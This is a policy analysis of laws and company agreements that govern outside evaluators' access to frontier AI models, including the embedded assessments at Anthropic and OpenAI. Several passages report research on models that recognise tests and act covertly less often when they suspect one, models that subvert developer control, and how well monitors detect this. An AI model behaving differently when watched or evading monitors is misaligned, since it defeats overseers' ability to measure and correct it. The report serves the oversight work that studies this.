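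Compliance audits can still answer some questions that outsiders can't. For example, an auditor with OpenAI's internal records could probably tell quickly whether the company was keeping its promise to test versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks, which its public reports left unclear. But a company that promises little can pass an audit easily, and a law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

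### California: from a veto to voluntary verification

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to the unredacted materials it needed, but would have assessed only compliance with the bill. Developers would also have had to consider in their own testing how people might modify a model after training, including by fine-tuning. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

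California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, doesn't require audits. A large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by writing that it seldom uses them. The law doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access to any model.

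SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a framework promised outside evaluators a helpful-only model before each release, the state could fine the company for withholding it. The company could avoid that risk by leaving the promise out.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing risk. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The law expressly doesn't require a developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, and has no clause on access. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

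The legislature also narrowed the bill. *SB 813*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version, describes two kinds of audit, including an assessment of a model "in accordance with an advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. A verifier can still offer to test models, but would have to negotiate access with each developer.

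SB 813 gives developers some reason to agree. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The agency also has to consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of a model "in operation", so it could turn down applicants whose methods never involve running a model. But that phrase suggests a model already in use, so it only weakly supports testing before release.

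The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These rules give customers some information about auditors, but they impose obligations on the auditors, not on the developers who would have to give evaluators a model without safeguards.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and requires neither an independent audit nor access for outside evaluators. In May 2026 a New York state senator introduced *S. 10373*, which would require a large developer to hire a third party every year to verify that it had complied with its framework. The verifier would receive unredacted documents and other materials reasonably necessary for the work.

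The bill would also require the regulator to "stipulate the level of access that large frontier developers must provide" by July 2028 and to review its rules every year. The regulator could then update the access requirements as testing methods changed, without a new law. But the access only has to allow "a meaningful assessment of compliance", so a developer could challenge a demand for fine-tuning access if the verifier had no reason to fine-tune the model to check compliance with the developer's framework. A developer that refused access would face the Act's existing fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

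Illinois has gone further than any other state. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From 1 January 2028, developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent audit every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the law may begin a new phase of regulation in which outsiders verify what developers disclose.

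The auditor gets "access to all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations". The text doesn't mention the model, any particular version, fine-tuning, sampling controls or tools. It is unclear whether a model counts as "materials", and even less clear whether an auditor needs one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the job as an audit of compliance with the Act and an assessment of internal controls, which sounds like work with records and interviews.

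The auditor's best argument for testing the model rests on a different provision, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models. The audit covers this provision because it covers every requirement in the same section of the Act. If a developer publicly claims that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon, an auditor could argue that it needs to run a version without refusals to check the claim. The developer would reply that the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so the auditor only needs to see the evidence the company had at the time, and a court might well agree.

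Even if the auditor did get a model, the security rules could make testing difficult. Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". These limits are sensible for someone reading confidential policies, but an evaluator who couldn't keep transcripts of the model's runs would struggle to check them for cheating afterwards, as METR had to do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

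The law has no separate fine for refusing access. A developer that has no audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. To apply these fines to a developer that refused access, the attorney general would first have to establish that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million.

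The timing also limits the audits, because a company can release several models in a year without waiting for the auditor. State officials are entitled to see only a redacted report, although the developer must keep a full copy. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

### Congress and the White House

The broadest federal demand for access is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers would have to hand over any materials the department needed and requested, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. Nobody could deploy such a model without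 complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill doesn't mention a helpful-only version, but a department with the weights could make its own. It could also fine-tune the model in other ways, choose any sampling settings and add its own tools. The department runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has more experience guarding secrets than most evaluators, but holding the weights would still carry a greater risk of theft than testing through an interface. The bill would give this access only to the government, so private evaluators such as METR would gain no right to it.

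The bill hasn't become law. In July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described a newer proposal as potentially the first comprehensive federal regime for frontier models. By then, attention had moved to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In June they had published *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft with sections on CAISI, verification organisations and whistleblowers. The draft has no formal status in Congress. In July they introduced a narrower bill that supplies the legislative text for one part of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

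That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, with no further action recorded by September. The bill sets up two checks on developers, depending on their size.

A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. The auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary", which is close to the Illinois law's wording but broader. The developer could still ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

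A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, at least every six months. Risks from models that the company uses only internally would count as well. This is a much better basis for testing, because the bill calls safeguards adequate only if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the chance of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would do, a simple version of the test is

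$$B > p \times H$$

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The model then passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 4 per cent. To tell whether that chance is 1 per cent or 10, the verifier has to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed, which it won't learn from reading the company's policies.

The verifier's access clause covers "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for its assessments. It also doesn't mention model versions, fine-tuning, sampling or tools. "Systems" could easily include the model, but the bill doesn't define the word, and a developer might claim that it means computer systems. The bill's definition of deployment helps the verifier a little because it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. The drafters evidently expected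 outsiders to receive models, and a developer wouldn't have to publish its release report just for giving a verifier a model. Illinois has a similar exclusion.

A verifier would therefore have a good chance of getting an existing helpful-only version if it asked for one. It would have more trouble making the developer train a new one, since a right of access to a company's systems doesn't obviously require the company to build something. A request to fine-tune through an interface the developer already runs falls somewhere between the two in difficulty.

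The penalties are more serious than in Illinois. A developer that refuses a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so four weeks of refusal could cost up to $28 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order access, which would help the verifier more than a fine would. The verifier has to describe any important limit the developer puts on its access in its report to the Commerce Department. The developer can redact some of this from the public version, but the department can ask for the full report.

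The bill also gives verifiers a reason to ask for good access. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The protection therefore seems not to cover a smaller accident during a test, and the victim of an incident like AISI's could still sue under the ordinary rules.

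The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could make the restriction depend on whether certain safeguards were in place. Such an order might stop evaluators from testing the model without those safeguards just when the tests were most urgent, unless it exempted them.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, and is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably block New York's idea of letting a state regulator set the level of access. The vague federal wording would then matter much more, because evaluators couldn't rely on a clearer state law.

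In May 2026 the White House was reportedly weighing a different approach, a mandatory government review of models before release. No binding requirement seems to have followed. Restrepo wrote in July that the executive branch had "reversed course toward pre-release evaluation". But CAISI's testing agreements and the White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed in September, are voluntary, so a developer can refuse a test under either without breaking the law.

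The table lists the measures that are law or still proposals. "None" in the last column means the measure gives outside evaluators no access that a developer could refuse.

| Measure | Status | Outside check | What the outsider gets | Fine for refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Not required | No right of access | None |
| SB 813, California | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary | No right of access | None |
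| AB 1405, California | Signed September 2026 | Registers auditors | Duties fall on auditors | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Effective January 2027 | Not required | No right of access | None |
| S. 10373, New York | Introduced May 2026 | Yearly, on compliance | Necessary materials, at a level the regulator sets | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yearly, on compliance | Necessary materials | No separate fine |
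| FRONTIER Act, large developers | In House committees | Yearly, on compliance | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | In House committees | At least every six months, on whether safeguards are adequate | The same, unredacted | Up to $1 million a day |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Government testing | Materials on request, possibly including weights | At least $1 million a day |

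### Whether a statute should name the access terms

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law", since capabilities and best practices change. The recent history of testing supports this argument. A law written in 2023 might have guaranteed evaluators access to log-probabilities, which are less useful for testing reasoning models, and set a token budget far too small for AISI's cyber ranges. If Congress then took several years to amend the law, developers could meet the old terms and refuse anything newer.

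Detailed rights can also create security problems. If a statute had unconditionally guaranteed evaluators realistic tools, developers would have found it harder to insist on sealed networks after the incidents of summer 2026. Developers also need to be able to refuse a fine-tuning job from an account that may be stolen.

Leaving the terms out lets the developer decide most of them in negotiation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, argues that oversight now relies "almost entirely on what developers" choose to disclose. The writer wants the bill to pass and works for Fathom, a non-profit that developed the IVO model and backs the FRONTIER Act. The claim fits the experience of METR, which had to accept OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 and give the company a right to review its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

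Competition between auditors could make this worse. Suppose one firm requires a helpful-only model, the right to fine-tune it and four weeks for testing, while another accepts the developer's own test results. The second firm is cheaper, faster and less likely to find anything alarming. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result and bars financial ties between the two, but a developer can still choose the less demanding firm. A legal minimum level of access would protect the stricter firm from losing work because of its standards. Federal licensing could do the same if the Commerce Department refused to license firms that never test a model.

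The objection that methods change is a good reason to keep token budgets and sampling settings out of statute. It is less convincing against a general rule that evaluators must be able to test the model version with the fewest safeguards and use any method an expected attacker could use. Attackers will keep trying to remove refusals whatever else changes, and such a rule would automatically cover new techniques. The EU's Code already has a similar rule. The department could set security conditions in regulations and update them, as the New York bill proposes for access.

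The FRONTIER Act would allow a requirement that evaluators get models without safeguards and the right to fine-tune them, even if Congress left its access clauses unchanged. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, and each verifier would have to submit its benchmarks and methods before getting a licence. The department could refuse any plan that relied only on the released version of a model. It could also approve plans that consisted mostly of reading documents, and developers could ask for that while it was writing the rules.

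## Evaluators' minimum terms and the contracts of autumn 2026

Until a government sets detailed terms, evaluators must negotiate their access with each developer. During 2025 and 2026, several published the terms they wanted. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, outsiders who can temporarily use a developer's internal systems.

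### The terms evaluators want

Conrad Stosz of the research lab Transluce and colleagues published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, in 2025. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access", which, like the EU's "adequate access", leaves developers and evaluators to argue about what a particular test needs. Its recommendation on fine-tuning is clearer, but it applies only when users can fine-tune the model.

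*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors' access depending on how much confidence the audit is supposed to provide. At the first level, which the paper considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now. An evaluator with poor access could still publish under this scheme, as long as it reported a low level of assurance.

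*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company, because much of the risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally, which evaluators can't see through an outside interface. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

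They also expect embedding to allow stronger security than remote testing. Evaluators' own systems can be vulnerable. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with the auditing organisation AVERI, concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it may be in a test and change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it thinks the situation is real and 5 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60 per cent of runs, the evaluator will measure

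$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20 = 11 \text{ per cent}$$

even though the rate in ordinary use could be close to 20.

Apollo saw an effect of this kind in a joint project with OpenAI, when researchers edited the reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the original 13.2 per cent would have underestimated the rate without those passages by almost half. The researchers had to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through a run, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

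Evaluators who read only a model's reasoning can miss cases where it recognises a test without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's tools may have misread some of those activations, but an evaluator who had only the text could not have looked for such signs.

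Apollo therefore asks for raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations as a minimum. It also wants evaluators to be able to use any steering method that the developer uses to make a model less aware of tests. A simple form of steering starts by finding the direction $v$ in which the model's activations differ between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look real. If $v$ has length one and $h$ is the model's activation at some point, the developer replaces it with

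$$h' = h - \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the whole component along $v$. A developer could let evaluators choose $\lambda$ through an interface without showing them $h$ or the weights. Anthropic suppressed signals of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some forms of misbehaviour increased. The change might damage the model in other ways, so evaluators would need to check that removing an unrelated direction of similar strength doesn't have the same effect.

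Apollo's last request is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule would cover new methods automatically, but it would reward a developer for testing less, since a company that never steers its models would not have to offer steering. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome because it evaluates models for the leading developers. Still, the o3 result is good evidence that outputs alone can mislead, regardless of who does the testing.

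### What METR proposed in October

METR began setting out its terms in July, when it published an outline of how outsiders could investigate a model's behaviour after an incident. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's approach as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

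Reuters reports that METR asked for more in October, proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR also wanted evaluators to be able to run experiments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions would have. This access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

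With that access, evaluators could do much more than fine-tune a finished model through an interface. For example, they could repeat part of the original training without one set of tasks and see whether an unwanted behavior disappeared. They would also see some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so METR's proposal is harder for developers to accept than a request for a helpful-only version.

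Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer has made. Both sides then know what the work is meant to establish, but the evaluators may miss a danger that the developer has made no claim about.

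### What the White House Accord requires

The leading American developers had by then made one joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. The Accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force.

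Anthropic and OpenAI, the two main signatories with embedding programmes, describe the outside checks slightly differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description includes a right to a helpful-only model, a right to fine-tune or a minimum testing period. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an auditor who mostly reads documents, as it could under the Illinois law.

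### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

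METR is in the highest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and much wider access. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

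This is a clear improvement on METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI the right to approve the report. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks that preceded it.

Press accounts disagree about what METR can't see. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. An earlier Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says instead that Anthropic can redact them from METR's publications, as does UA.News. A restriction only on publishing the architecture would hardly interfere with METR's tests, but if METR can't see the architecture at all, some research on the model's internals could become difficult or impossible.

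SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. The review mainly checks Anthropic's analysis, unlike SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI supplied a version of the model that was helpful-only in biology.

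Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for it directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture shouldn't have been chosen. METR depends less on developers' money. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid.

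Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but bank inspectors don't need an invitation, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four assessments

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as pilots. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi reproduces many of the terms and much of the criticism.

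Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether demanding tests can make them do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

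For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and the tools and computing power to run its own tests. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning, with the available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

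METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run to use reinforcement learning. METR can sample relevant checkpoints and examine what the model did during training and the records from monitors that look for misbehaviour. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and can run "elicitation experiments". A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors had not yet been agreed.

Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and receives selected unreleased models and computing power. Goodfire will use its own software to analyse model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he has a point, since a company that helps to debug a training run is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

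The table compares the agreements. "Not stated" means the point appears in neither the quoted terms nor the press reports, though a private contract may cover it.

| Agreement | Unmitigated versions | Fine-tuning | Sampling of checkpoints | Tools and computing | Duration | Limits and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Company computers and internal tools; computing budget not stated | Not stated | Customer data, privileged information and architecture, at least in publications |
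| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One chapter of a risk report; publication needs approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, selected ones | Provided for independent tests; amount not stated | Four months | Agreed claims and models; approved staff; some technical and security information |
| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | Not stated; "elicitation experiments" allowed | Yes, from one run | By agreement; amount not stated | Not stated | Other training runs, for now |
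| OpenAI and Transluce | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; selected unreleased models | Provided for independent tests; amount not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; analysis during training | Goodfire's own software; computing not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

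The first two columns contain none of the access that evaluators have requested for years, but METR or Apollo may still have it. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams use helpful-only models, METR's similar access could include them. A checkpoint that an evaluator queries through internal tools may also run without the classifiers that protect the public product, though the model could still refuse requests.

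Most of these assessments also concern alignment, and a helpful-only version can be the wrong choice for that, as it would have been in AISI's supply-chain test. The lack of a right to fine-tune is harder to excuse, since Apollo itself listed that right among the minimum terms in May.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, reported that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of this.

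Their most specific complaints are about access to staff and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo.

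Recent dismissals at OpenAI could make staff even more cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the company fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said the new terms showed that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. The former employees know the programme well, but they have a personal dispute with the company.

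OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An assessment of a single training run may not reveal much about most of those incidents.

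OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. She added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

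The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, especially while OpenAI is working out how to protect its secrets. But it doesn't explain why the pilots fell short of the pledge, because "employee-like" was Altman's own description and Anthropic had given METR something much closer to it a month earlier. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hadn't kept the promise by late November.

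The comparison with Anthropic is less one-sided if it includes every evaluator. Anthropic gave employee-like access to only one organisation, and SecureBio needs permission to publish. Apollo can publish two reports without a general veto by OpenAI, and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Nathan Calvin, another critic of METR's narrow brief, considered the projects reasonable if they lead to broader ones. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, was harsher, arguing that no investigation is truly independent if the company being investigated controls so much of it.

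### Why evaluators need both records and experiments

An evaluator who can read internal records but can't test the model depends on what the developer chose to measure. Suppose OpenAI's monitors have recorded no attempt by a model to subvert its controls. This is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one. Let $\pi$ be the evaluator's initial estimate of the chance that an attempt occurred, and $d$ the chance that the monitors would have detected it. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that there was an attempt despite the clean record is

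$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20 per cent estimate that subversion has happened, and the monitors have found none. If the monitors detect nine attempts in ten, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If they detect only three in ten, it is still about 15 per cent. Apollo's finding on whether subversion has already happened therefore depends on its finding about whether anyone would notice.

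The most direct way to estimate $d$ is to have a model attempt forbidden actions in a sealed environment and count how many the monitors catch. This doesn't work if the model always refuses, so the evaluator has to prompt or fine-tune it to misbehave, or start with a version that has fewer safeguards. METR had already run one stress test of OpenAI's monitors, so the company evidently accepts the need for such experiments in some form.

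Experiments also help to establish causes. Training records might show that a model received a reward after hiding a mistake, but not whether the reward made the model more likely to hide the next one. To find out, researchers could train one copy with the suspicious tasks and another without them, then compare the two. When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it trained a model on tasks that reward cheating. METR's proposal would give outsiders the code for similar work. It is unclear from the published terms of OpenAI's pilots whether the tools and computing power they provide include training.

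Sampling checkpoints can partly replace such an experiment because it shows when a behaviour appeared. If a model cheats in 1 per cent of runs at one checkpoint and 5 per cent at a later one, the evaluator needs about 280 runs from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But the model will have learned many other things between the two checkpoints, so the comparison can narrow down the cause without proving it.

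Evaluators who can run experiments still need records and access to staff. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems was more than a hundred times lower in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. An evaluator who tested that set-up thoroughly could still have missed the danger inside the company. Tests of a model also don't show which monitors are running, who can switch them off, or whether the developer trained the model to keep bad plans out of its reasoning. METR had to ask OpenAI about that last point when it tested GPT-5.

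Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". But under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a model behaves differently when a certain monitor is off, Apollo may need to test this itself before reporting it. Restricting experiments would therefore also limit what Apollo can publish from its interviews.

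Both kinds of work take time and skilled people. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said afterwards that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. Apollo's six people have four months, but they must answer four large questions and also build and run their own tests.
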